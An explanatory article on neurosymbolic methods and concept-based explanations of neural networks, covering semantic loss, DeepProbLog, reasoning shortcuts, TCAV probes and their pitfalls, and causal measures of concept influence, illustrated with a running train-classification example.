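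The two methods agree on this rule but not on all rules. The statement "the train has a passenger car or it does not" is always true, so its probability is 1, but at a score of 0.9 its fuzzy truth is only 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Fuzzy logic can also penalize two equivalent rules differently, but it is faster to compute. The semantic loss sums over combinations of concepts, and twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million combinations, so it is practical only because a program first compiles the rules into a more compact circuit. Logic Tensor Networks avoid this sum, but Marconato and colleagues report that they get stuck in poor solutions more easily.

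After a network has been trained with a semantic loss, a user can check its outputs against the rules and find which rule a prediction violates. If the network reports a passenger car, a reinforced car and "not type A", at least one of the three outputs is wrong. But a prediction that violates no rule comes with no explanation, because the network outputs the concepts and the label side by side, and the label need not depend on the concepts.

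### A reasoning layer after the concepts

DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes the label depend on the concepts through a logic program. A neural network supplies the probabilities of the concepts, and the program adds up the probabilities of all combinations that lead to a given label:

P(label | input) = Σ P(concepts | input), over all combinations from which the label follows

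Marconato and colleagues use the example of a car that must stop exactly when its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. A red light alone has probability 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72, a pedestrian alone 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02, and both together 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18. The probability of "stop" is the sum of these, 0.92. Every step is differentiable, so training on the label "stop" adjusts the network that produced the probabilities for the two concepts.

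Here the user can read a proof that the car must stop: there is a red light, and cars must stop at red lights. Each premise drawn from the picture has a probability. As in a concept bottleneck model, the explanation is faithful for the step from premises to conclusion, but the step from pixels to "red light" remains opaque.

Abductive learning trains a network by reasoning backwards from the label to what the network should have read. Suppose the task is to add two handwritten digits, and the network reads 4 and 6 in a picture labelled 9. A reasoning program searches for the closest reading that adds up to 9 and trains the network on it as though a person had annotated the digits. This works with any reasoning program, since the program doesn't have to be differentiable. But if closeness means the number of changed digits, 4 and 5 is as close as 3 and 6, so the program can easily train the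 network on the wrong reading.

### What an enforced rule guarantees

The semantic loss uses the rules only during training, so the finished network can break them on new pictures even if its penalty on the training pictures was zero. DeepProbLog gives any label that contradicts the rules a probability of zero. Logic Tensor Networks fall between the two, because they first choose the most probable concepts and then the label that best fits the rules. If the chosen concepts contradict each other, such as a light that is both red and green, no label can remove the contradiction.

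Stan and colleagues advise practitioners to prefer injection when a property must hold by construction. This advice suits enforced rules but not penalties, whose effect depends on their weight and the data. Penalties have practical advantages, though, because the trained network needs no reasoning program and runs faster.

Even an enforced rule applies only to what the network detects. DeepProbLog guarantees that the car stops whenever the network detects a pedestrian, but the car may not stop if the network misses one. Enforcement can also make a misread concept harder to notice, because the output always looks consistent with the rules. A network trained with a penalty may break a rule when it misreads a concept, which reveals the error.

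A wrong rule can make a network worse at recognizing the concepts in the rule. Suppose engineers mistakenly write that every train with a reinforced car is type A, and a training picture shows a freight train with double walls, labelled "not type A". If the network correctly gives "reinforced car" a score of 0.95, enforcing the rule limits the correct label's probability to 0.05. Training can then reduce the loss only by lowering that score, so the network learns to overlook double walls on freight trains. If the rule is instead added as a penalty, it also pushes the score down, but the separate label output can remain correct.

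A network can also satisfy a correct rule without learning anything from it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes how a network can satisfy "if P, then Q" by never predicting P. Given the rule that a train with a passenger car has a locomotive, it could stop reporting passenger cars and never learn to recognise a locomotive. The risk is greatest when few examples have labels and the rules provide most of the guidance.

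### An expert knowledge graph as a training signal

X-NeSyL, which Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues published in 2022, compares explanations of a network's predictions with expert knowledge. They tested it on MonuMAI, a collection of photographs of Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque monuments. An expert knowledge graph links each style to its typical elements, such as the horseshoe arch to Hispanic-Muslim buildings and the pointed arch to Gothic ones. One part of the network detects the elements in a photograph, and another predicts the style from them.

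During training, the method computes Shapley values to estimate how much each detected element contributes to each style. If a horseshoe arch counts in favour of "Gothic", which contradicts the graph, the training loss increases. The method therefore uses the graph to penalise how elements contribute to the network's outputs, whereas a semantic loss penalises the outputs themselves. It does not enforce the graph when the network is in use.

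A user can see which elements the network found, where it found them, how much each contributed, and which contributions conflict with the graph. These conflicts need interpretation, because the graph may be incomplete. For example, architects reused old elements in later styles, and a network that learned this from the photographs would conflict with a graph that omits it. The method also needs people to mark the elements in the training photographs, so it requires at least as much annotation as a concept bottleneck model.

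### Networks that learn their own rules

Often nobody can write the rules down in advance. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, designed a layer that makes a network's use of concepts simple enough to turn into a rule after training. For each class, the layer adds up the absolute values of the weights leading from each concept, and converts these sums into shares α that total 1. Training penalises the entropy of the shares:

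L = L_label + λ · H(α), where H(α) = −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ

The entropy is zero when one concept has the whole share and highest when all concepts have equal shares, so the penalty favours a few important concepts. The layer then divides each share by the largest one and multiplies the concept's score by the result. For the trains, suppose the weights add up to 4.0 for "passenger car", 4.0 for "reinforced car", 4.2 for "empty train" and 1.0 for "long wagon". With the standard setting, the multipliers are 0.82, 0.82, 1 and 0.04. "Long wagon" has almost no effect on the prediction, and the explanation omits it because its multiplier is below 0.5.

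To write the rule, a program rounds the remaining concept scores and the output to 0 or 1 and lists the combinations that occur. A non-empty type A train with both special cars yields the clause "passenger car and reinforced car and not empty train". The program joins the clauses with "or", starting with those that cover the most examples, and stops when another clause no longer improves accuracy on held-out data.

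Barbiero and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In the table, consistency measures how often the same concepts appear in the rules from five training runs on different parts of the data. All values are percentages.

| Task | Accuracy | Ordinary network | Decision tree | Fidelity of the rules | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival after intensive care | 79.1 | 77.8 | 77.5 | 79.1 | 28.8 |
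| Electoral democracy or not | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.6 | 90.9 | 46.3 |
| Odd or even digit | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Bird species | 93.0 | 93.1 | 81.6 | 99.9 | 35.5 |

The network is almost as accurate as an ordinary one and clearly more accurate than decision trees on two tasks, although the researchers limited the trees' height to keep their rules short. However, the rule and the network disagree for about one intensive-care patient in five, possibly because rounding loses information. Consistency is also low, so another training run would probably give a rule with largely different concepts, which is a problem for a doctor who wants to know what matters for survival.

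In the Deep Concept Reasoner (Barbiero et al., 2023), a logical rule computes each prediction. For each input, small neural networks choose which concepts the rule includes and whether each is negated. The model then uses fuzzy logic to evaluate the rule on the concept scores. The user can read the exact rule behind a prediction, so the explanation is faithful to this step. But the networks choose the rule using long lists of numbers that represent the concepts, so the user cannot see why different inputs get different rules.

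### Reasoning shortcuts

All these explanations rely on "passenger car" in a rule referring to a passenger car in the picture. Suppose a train is "type B" if it has a passenger car or a reinforced car but not both (exclusive or). A network trained on labelled pictures and this rule, without concept annotations, learns to mark each concept as present exactly when it is absent.

| True passenger car | True reinforced car | Type B | Reported passenger car | Reported reinforced car | Type B by the rule |
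|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

Flipping one concept reverses the label, and flipping the other reverses it back, so the network labels every possible train correctly. Its loss is as low as that of a network with the correct concepts, so training on more pictures would not fix the concepts. A solution that satisfies the rules and labels but gives the concepts the wrong meaning is called a reasoning shortcut. This differs from leakage, which adds information to a concept that may otherwise be correct.

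The double flip is one of 15 shortcuts in this task. Two combinations of concepts belong to type B, and the network may report either one for each, which gives 2 · 2 = 4 possibilities. The other two combinations also give four possibilities. Of the 4 · 4 = 16 ways to report the concepts, only one is correct. With three concepts and a label that depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd, the same calculation gives 4⁴ · 4⁴ − 1 = 65,535 shortcuts.

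The rule for stopping a car has the same weakness. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights always stops correctly, but its explanation gives a red light as the reason even when the road ahead is full of people. Marconato and colleagues point out that if engineers reused the network's concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive on with pedestrians in front of it.

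#### How often they occur

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato et al., 2023) measured how often networks learn shortcuts. In one task, the network received three bits and had to pass them on to a rule that computed whether their sum was odd. The network did not have to recognise anything, and the training data included every combination of bits. In another task, the network saw two handwritten digits, with their sum as the label. For each method, the researchers collected 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly and counted how many had learned a shortcut.

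| Method | Three bits | Sum of two digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% |
| Semantic loss | 100% | 82.9% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% |
| Any of the three, with each bit or digit processed separately | 0% | 0% |

A network that processes both digits together can swap them without changing the sum, which is impossible if it processes each digit on its own. Separate processing was not enough to give the digits their proper meaning when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. The F1 score combines missed and false detections and reaches 100 for perfect results. With the semantic loss, it was 99.3 for the sums but 0.2 for the digits, so hardly any digit had its proper meaning.

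The most realistic test used BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. The test used DeepProbLog, chosen because it enforces the traffic rules.

| Method | F1, actions | F1, concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog, with a penalty for using few concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog, with concept annotations | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog, with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
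| Concept model with unnamed units, no rules | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Training with the rules alone gave good action predictions but poor concept predictions. Adding annotations improved the concept predictions but lowered the action score by about three points. Sawada and Nakamura's model with a side channel, shown in the last row, matched the best concept score without using any rules, but it does not guarantee that its actions obey them. Some of the remaining errors come from the annotations, which often omit the concepts that permit a left turn.

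These tests show that shortcuts are common in benchmarks, but researchers chose or built several of these benchmarks because they allow shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues concede that it is hard to estimate how often shortcuts occur in real applications. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) collects tasks that allow shortcuts, with their rules and data, and concludes that learning good concepts is far from solved for networks with or without rules.

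#### When they disappear

The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the training data, the loss and the structure of the network. Some rules allow no shortcuts. For example, if the concepts c₁ and c₂ are each 0 or 1 and the label is 2c₁ + c₂, each of the four labels comes from exactly one combination, so a network that predicts every label correctly also predicts every concept correctly. If the label is "c₁ or c₂", three combinations give the same label, so a network can predict the label correctly from the wrong concepts.

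More varied data can settle the meanings when the rules allow it. Suppose a network that processes digits separately is trained only on examples in which 4 and 5 make 9, and 3 and 2 make 5. It could classify 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. An added example in which two 5s make 10 fixes the meaning of 5, and hence of 4. Another in which 5 and 3 make 8 fixes 3, and hence 2.

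In 2023, Wang and colleagues proved a more general condition for networks that apply the same function to every part of the input. The condition is that when all parts have the same concept, different concepts must give different labels. Addition meets it because two 0s make 0 and two 1s make 2, but exclusive or does not, because both pairs give 0. When the condition holds, fewer label errors eventually mean fewer concept errors, but the bound is loose. With two digits, the concept error can be on the order of the square root of the label error, so a network that gets 1% of sums wrong could get roughly 10% of digits wrong.

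Engineers can check a task for reasoning shortcuts before training. A tool by Bortolotti and colleagues estimates the number of shortcuts, assuming that the network processes the parts of the input separately. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a logic program to determine whether the rules permit any reading other than the intended one. In one example, four outputs should stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require the first and last to add up to 3 and the middle two to do the same. Eight assignments of the digits satisfy these rules. Fixing the first output as 0 leaves two, and also fixing the second as 1 leaves only the correct one.

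Testing only swaps of two concepts can miss shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues give an example in which each of three outputs must be one more than the previous, with 0 following 2. Any single swap breaks a rule, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 are as valid as 0, 1, 2. They also prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. The check covers only the rules and assumes that the engineers know the intended meaning of every output.

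#### Remedies and their costs

Annotating the concepts is the most reliable remedy, but it requires the work that rules were meant to avoid. In the worst case, the annotations must cover every combination of concepts, because a flexible network could learn the correct meanings for the annotated combinations and wrong ones for the rest.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) needs far fewer annotations. Their network represents each concept by a prototype, the average of its internal representations of a few labelled examples, and assigns new inputs to the nearest prototype. They report that the network learns much better concepts on several benchmarks, including BDD-OIA. Their guarantee assumes that examples of the same concept form separate clusters inside the network, which is doubtful for concepts that look different in each example. According to Marconato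 and colleagues, no remedy tested on BDD-OIA, including prototypes and full annotation, has removed all its shortcuts.

A more specific rule can help too. If engineers add the rule that a light is never red and green at once, the network can no longer classify a pedestrian next to a green light as a red light. This requires an expert who knows which rule to add, and it isn't possible in arithmetic, where adding rules would change what addition means.

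Training on a second task with the same concepts has a similar effect. In the 2023 experiments, a network trained on both the sums and the products of a few digit pairs reached an F1 score of at least 98 for the digits, while one trained on sums alone scored about 0. The choice of tasks and examples matters. The sums and products of two pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, do not rule out every shortcut, although Marconato and colleagues conclude that they do. At least one more example is necessary, because swapping the meanings of 4 and 5 still gives a sum of 9 and a product of 20.

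Other remedies need no new labels but eliminate only some shortcuts. Engineers can require the network to reconstruct the picture from its concepts, which prevents it from merging two digits into one concept. The network can still swap the two digits' concepts, since this loses no information. Processing objects separately worked perfectly for digits, but in a street scene another program must first find the objects, and that program also makes mistakes.

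If shortcuts remain, a method called *bears* can at least make the network's predictions of the affected concepts less certain. It trains five to ten networks and pushes them to give the concepts different meanings. The networks still agree on a concept if the labels and rules settle its meaning. If one network detects a pedestrian and another a red light, their average is uncertain, which shows the user which part of the explanation to distrust and which concepts to have people annotate first. The drawback is that the method needs several networks instead of one.

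A single ordinary network cannot easily represent this uncertainty, because it usually scores each concept independently. For a type B train, it should give probability 0.5 to "passenger car only" and 0.5 to "reinforced car only". But independent scores of 0.5 for each concept would also give probability 0.25 to a train with both, which is not type B. NeSyDM, a newer method, avoids this by filling in the concepts step by step, so later ones can depend on earlier ones.

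#### When the rules are learned too

A network that learns its own rules has more ways to go wrong, because errors in the concepts and errors in the rules can cancel out. Marconato and colleagues report that these joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber the ordinary ones, and that many of the remedies lose their effect. Even with correct concepts, a network can learn a wrong rule. For example, a network might have to learn whether the sum of two digits is odd from training data that never shows an even digit followed by an odd one. If it codes even as 0 and odd as 1, it can subtract the second code from the first. This correctly gives 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, but it gives −1 instead of 1 for the missing combination.

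## Testing whether a network's inner layers represent a chosen concept

An analyst who cannot retrain the type A network but has its file can still choose a concept, such as "passenger car", and test whether one of the layers represents it.

The usual tool is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations and classifies the concept as present if the sum exceeds a threshold. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) used such probes to estimate how a concept influences the network's answer. This method, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), spread widely. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2022) reviewed nine papers that link inner representations to understandable concepts, and six of them mention concept activation vectors.

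### From examples to a score

The analyst collects pictures with passenger cars and pictures without, runs both sets through the network and records the activations *a* at one layer. Training the probe then gives a weight for each neuron and a constant *b* such that, as far as possible,

v · a + b > 0 with the concept, and v · a + b < 0 without it

Here *v* · *a* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The list of weights *v*, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector. It gives the direction in which the activations have to move for the probe to detect a passenger car.

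The next step is to find out how the score for type A responds to a small shift in this direction. Let *h* be the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into that score. The sensitivity for a picture *x* is the directional derivative:

S(x) = lim [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v, as ε approaches 0

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score rises with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which the sensitivity is positive:

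TCAV = (type A pictures with S(x) > 0) / (all type A pictures)

Suppose the layer has only two neurons and the probe's weights are 3 and 4. The weight vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by that length gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The gradients below are invented.

| Type A train | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger car and reinforced car | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Passenger car and reinforced car | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 |
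| Passenger car and reinforced car | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| Empty train | (−2, 0.25) | −1.0 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Only the sign matters, so a sensitivity of 0.2 counts as much as one of 2.0. The negative value for the empty train makes sense, because a train with a passenger car would no longer be empty. A user who sees only the score would not learn that the concept favours type A for some trains and counts against it for others.

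Any two sets of pictures yield a direction, even if both are random, and a meaningless direction can get an extreme score. For instance, if all the layers after the probed one are linear, the gradient is the same for every picture, so the sensitivities all have the same sign and almost every direction scores either 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set of negative examples each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, they used this test to discard a high score for "dotted" in pictures of zebras.

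The test eliminates directions whose scores vary from run to run, but not a stable direction that represents something other than the chosen concept. If all the pictures with passenger cars have dark backgrounds, every run will find a direction for darkness.

### The original experiments

To test TCAV where the right answer was known, Kim and colleagues printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, since a network that had relied on the captions would do badly. All four networks relied mainly on the image for cabs, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, the networks trained with more wrong captions relied more on the image, and their TCAV scores for the image were higher. Fifty people who saw heat maps for two of the networks correctly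 identified whether the image or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Captions and cucumbers look very different, so this was an easy case for a probe. The researchers also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The score for a type of aneurysm was fairly high at level 1, although doctors associate it with a higher level. Consistent with this, the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2. A doctor could use such a result to decide what to correct in the network.

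### Letting an ontology choose the concepts

TCAV leaves the choice of concepts and example pictures to the analyst, who may not know the domain. In 2024, Amara, Samuel and König-Ries, in *Integrating domain knowledge for enhanced concept model explainability in Plant Disease classification*, took the concepts from an ontology of tomato diseases. It defines bacterial spot like this:

BacterialSpot ≡ TomatoBacterialDisease ⊓ ∃hasSymptom.BacterialSpotsOnLeaf ⊓ ∃hasColor.(Black ⊔ Yellow ⊔ DarkBrown ⊔ LightGreen) ⊓ ∃hasShape.ShapeOfLeafAbnormality

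A program reads the colours, symptom and shape from each definition and produces 30 example pictures per concept. For a colour, it generates plain pictures in varying shades. For a symptom, it cuts patches from greyscale pictures of diseased leaves and joins four together. For a shape, it extracts the leaf's outline. Photographs of healthy leaves serve as negative examples, and the significance test uses 70 random vectors for comparison. The method uses the ontology only to supply the list of concepts, whereas other methods pass the probes' outputs to a reasoner.

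The network distinguishes nine diseases and healthy leaves with 92% accuracy. For mosaic virus, the colour yellow scored 0.97 and mosaic patches scored 0.90, which is consistent with the ontology. For target spot, the symptom did not matter, which Amara and colleagues link to the fact that 30% of the network's "target spot" diagnoses are wrong. However, the symptom of septoria leaf spot did not matter either, and only 10% of those diagnoses are wrong. None of the concepts contributed to the diagnosis of spider mites, although the network recognised 99% of the cases. The researchers suspect that it had learned some quirk of the dataset.

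The example pictures may also explain a low score. A probe can distinguish a plain brown picture from a healthy leaf because the brown picture contains no leaf, and a greyscale patch from a photograph because the patch has no colour. The network may therefore have learned the symptom even though the vector does not represent it. The ontology makes the choice of concepts less arbitrary, but it cannot ensure that each vector represents the concept it is named after.

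### What a probe has learned

If a layer has more neurons than there are training examples, only a linear probe's accuracy on new examples is informative, because the probe can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even with randomly assigned labels. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 concepts on 100 pictures each, and every probe classified all its training pictures correctly.

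In language models, a probe can do well even on new sentences by memorising which label goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure this with control tasks, in which they assign each word an arbitrary label, so that "table" might always be 3 and "run" always 1, and train a second probe to predict these labels. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy but its control reaches 90%, memorisation could explain most of its success. A control accuracy of 60% would make the result more credible. Researchers still use such controls. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), for example, subtracts the result for control probes from the result for real ones.

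A random-label control does not reveal whether a probe has learned the concept or something correlated with it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe for each of 148 concepts, such as "horse", and collected pictures without the concept that the probe misclassified as containing it. They then trained a second probe for each concept with these pictures as the positive examples. The second probes were trained without any pictures of the concept, yet they detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the standard probes. Backgrounds do not account for all of this accuracy, since a cow mistaken for a horse also has legs and a tail.

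Replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures checks more directly whether probes rely on the surroundings. The accuracy of standard probes fell from 83% to 55%, while guessing would give 50%. Part of the drop may come from the unnatural look of the edited pictures, but most probes clearly depended on the surroundings. The researchers compared several ways to reduce this dependence.

| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Positive evidence located on the object |
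|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9 | 55.1 | 16.1 |
| Difference of averages | 80.4 | 53.5 | 14.3 |
| Trained on object outlines | 63.3 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
| Standard, ignoring position | 84.8 | 57.1 | 18.6 |
| Object outlines, ignoring position | 72.8 | 60.7 | 22.5 |

The difference of averages, also called a pattern vector, is the average activations with the concept minus the average without it. It copes well with noise and small example sets, but it also captures everything that tends to accompany the concept, and more examples do not help much. A probe can instead be trained on outlines to mark where the object is, but only for things that have an outline. A probe that ignores position gives a feature the same weight everywhere in the picture, which helps because fewer weights are available to fit accidental patterns. For "building", standard probes often responded to an upper corner of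 the picture, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. None of the corrections comes close to solving the problem.

Another remedy is to draw the positive and negative examples from the same class. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this as usually necessary when the concept is a confounder, such as a ruler in a medical photograph. Otherwise the direction mixes the confounder with the real signs of the disease. The remedy is less suitable for concepts that define the class. For example, no train outside type A has both a passenger car and a reinforced car, so a probe for passenger cars trained only on those trains could learn to detect single walls instead.

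### Results that change with the examples and the layer

The examples affect the explanation as well as the probe's accuracy. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that different example datasets led to very different explanations of the same model, and that the concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. They recommend using only easily learned concepts, and no more than 32 of them, because longer explanations were much less useful to people.

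In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested how the choice of negative examples affects probes of a network that detects melanoma. Probes for medical concepts such as irregular streaks were only 50–65% accurate when the negatives were random images, and 60–75% accurate when they were skin images in which experts had marked the concept as absent. Probes for rulers and dark corners reached 80–90%, so an audit of this kind would detect artefacts more reliably than medical signs.

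The same researchers built Elements, a dataset of simple coloured shapes, in which they knew what defined each class. According to TCAV, a cross raised the score for the class "solid red squares" at one layer and lowered it at another, although the probes for shapes were over 93% accurate at every layer. The researchers measured agreement between layers on a scale from 0 (evenly split on the direction of the influence) to 1 (all agree). The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on photographs, so such contradictions are the exception. Still, 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% of those for the photograph network were 0.5 or lower.

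Some inconsistency between layers is unavoidable. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a direction in one layer can have the same effect as a direction in a later layer, for every input, only if the layers between them are linear or satisfy an unlikely periodic condition. They suggest that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, and advise testing several layers. Simply choosing the layer with the most accurate probe is risky. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers in which the direction for "dog" had no special effect on the scores of dog breeds.

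### Correlated concepts

In one version of Elements, only triangles could be red. "Red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is irrelevant to that class. The network had correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably did not use the colour. They attribute the high TCAV score to the similarity between the directions for "red" and "triangle". But perfect accuracy shows only that the network does not need the colour, so redness could still slightly raise its output for the class. TCAV counts a slight increase as much as a large one.

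Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, avoided this ambiguity by using an artefact the network could not have learned. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without the artefact, a microscope lens, then added the lens to more and more of the melanoma pictures used for the audit. The network did not change, but as the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the probe's score for the lens grew to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts.

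Their own method, ICON, considers all the concepts together with the correct answer. It looks for a weighted sum of concepts and a weighted sum of activations that vary together as strongly as possible, subtracts both, and repeats the search on what is left. Within each pair, the concept with the largest weight gets credit first, and the others get credit only for variation that it does not explain. The result divides up the variance of a layer, a measure of how much its activations differ between inputs:

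1 = sum of the shares of all concepts and the correct answer + unexplained share

ICON attributed less than 1% to the lens in the last two layers in every audit. For a network that detects binge drinking in brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, the probe gave high scores to sex, several health measures and drinking itself, while ICON attributed the final layer mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For a network that estimates age from brain scans, the probe ranked employment status highest after age, but a statistical test that accounted for age and other concepts found no significant link between employment status and the network's estimate.

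ICON's rule for dividing the credit is a convention. If a network uses two correlated concepts, the weaker one may get almost no credit, so ICON avoids false positives at the risk of missing a real influence. ICON also assumes that layers represent concepts linearly. Users can at least tell that something is missing, because ICON leaves about 22% of the age estimate unexplained. Rane and colleagues advise confirming ICON's findings with other tests, since the method relies only on correlations.

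### From readable to used

Even a probe that detects exactly the right concept does not show that the network uses it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that later layers may not use information that a probe can read. Madsen and colleagues give this as one reason to build concepts into a model during training.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, separates three claims about a concept. A concept is weakly decodable if a probe can read it from inputs like those in its training set. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after someone changes the relevant part of the input, for example by erasing the circle from a wagon. It is steerable if changing the activations changes the model's decisions. TCAV provides some evidence of steerability, but only for very small changes along a direction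 that may not match the concept.

A stronger test removes the direction from the activations and runs the rest of the network:

a′ = a − (v · a) v

With v = (0.6, 0.8) and activations (5, 5), v · a is 7, and subtracting 7v leaves (0.8, −0.6). The weighted sum v · a′ is now 0 for every picture, so the probe can no longer use this direction to distinguish trains. The network probably depended on the direction if its answers change far more than after removing a random direction, and probably did not if they hardly change. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test for language models in 2021 as amnesic probing. They found that a probe's accuracy need not correspond to how important the information is for the model's task.

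Canby and colleagues emphasised in 2025 that the removal must be complete and selective. If a second direction also encodes passenger cars, the network may still use it, and the concept will wrongly appear irrelevant. The concept may wrongly appear important if the removed direction also encodes the darkness of the background.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked these twice, by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed up to 27% of the answers, while removing the same number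 of features that ranked high only for matching the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

Some advantage for the shared features was to be expected, because the researchers selected them partly for their effect on the answer. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The result is still evidence against inferring a model's reasons from a probe's weights. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) similarly reports that, in two smaller language models, the features behind the probe's score were mostly not the ones that drove the text.

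*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) shows that probes can also be a poor guide to which layer to intervene on. In the model Chameleon-7B, a probe with access to all the activations succeeded at every layer, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. In another model, BAGEL, a probe could read the feature at some layers, but changing the activations along a single direction had no effect. BAGEL may still use the feature through several directions at once.

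### A causal definition of a concept's influence

Intervening on a direction in a network's inner layers always leaves some doubt about whether that direction matches the concept. Another approach is to change the concept in the input, such as by turning a dog in a picture into a cat, and observe the result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that pairs of original and altered inputs can help identify the activations through which a concept affects the output, but require more specialised data than a probe does.

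Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, define influence without reference to the inner layers. Their measure is the probability of sufficiency:

PS = P(type A after adding a passenger car | not type A and no passenger car before)

Suppose an analyst takes 100 trains without a passenger car that the network classifies as "not type A", and adds a passenger car to each. If the network now classifies 40 of them as type A, the probability of sufficiency is 0.4. If the network follows the definition of type A, these should be the 40 trains that already had a reinforced car. Unlike a TCAV score, this number is directly meaningful to a user because it measures how often adding the concept would change the network's answer.

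The calculation needs a causal model of the concepts and a way to turn changed concepts into a new input. The causal model is needed because concepts affect one another. For example, adding a passenger car to an empty train means the train is no longer empty. If the data do not determine the causal model, the framework gives a range instead of a single number. Bjøru and colleagues demonstrate the framework on classifiers of celebrity photographs and stress that an explanation holds only under the assumptions used to produce it. If the program that adds a passenger car also darkens the background, the result will again mix the influence of the car with that of the background.

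## Translating inner activations into an ontology and reasoning from them

A user can find out which concepts a layer represents by using probes, but needs background knowledge to connect those concepts to the network's answer. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite take this knowledge from an ontology. For each chosen concept, they train a small probe, called a mapping network, on the activations of the main network, which is the one they want to explain. A reasoner then combines the concepts that the mapping networks detect in an image with the ontology's axioms and searches for an argument that leads to the main network's output.

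### Mapping networks

A mapping network is either a single neuron, which makes it a linear probe, or three layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons, which can also detect concepts that no weighted sum of activations captures. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained each mapping network on 800 pictures labelled with its concept, whereas each main network had needed 25,000. They studied the type A network and similar networks for two other classes, type B and type C.

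They expected to find mainly relevant concepts. A concept is relevant to type A if adding it to some set of facts about a train makes type A provable when it was not before, without causing a contradiction. "Reinforced car" is relevant because it completes the proof for a train with a passenger car, whereas "open-roof car" never completes a proof. Of the 11 concepts tested, the relevant ones typically gave the most accurate mappings, and they could not extract "open-roof car" from any of the three networks.

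In *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network* (2025), de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite returned to the type A network and looked for single neurons that respond to a concept. For each of four relevant concepts, the 20 best neurons detected the concept with an average accuracy of 97–99%, compared with 60–84% for four irrelevant concepts.

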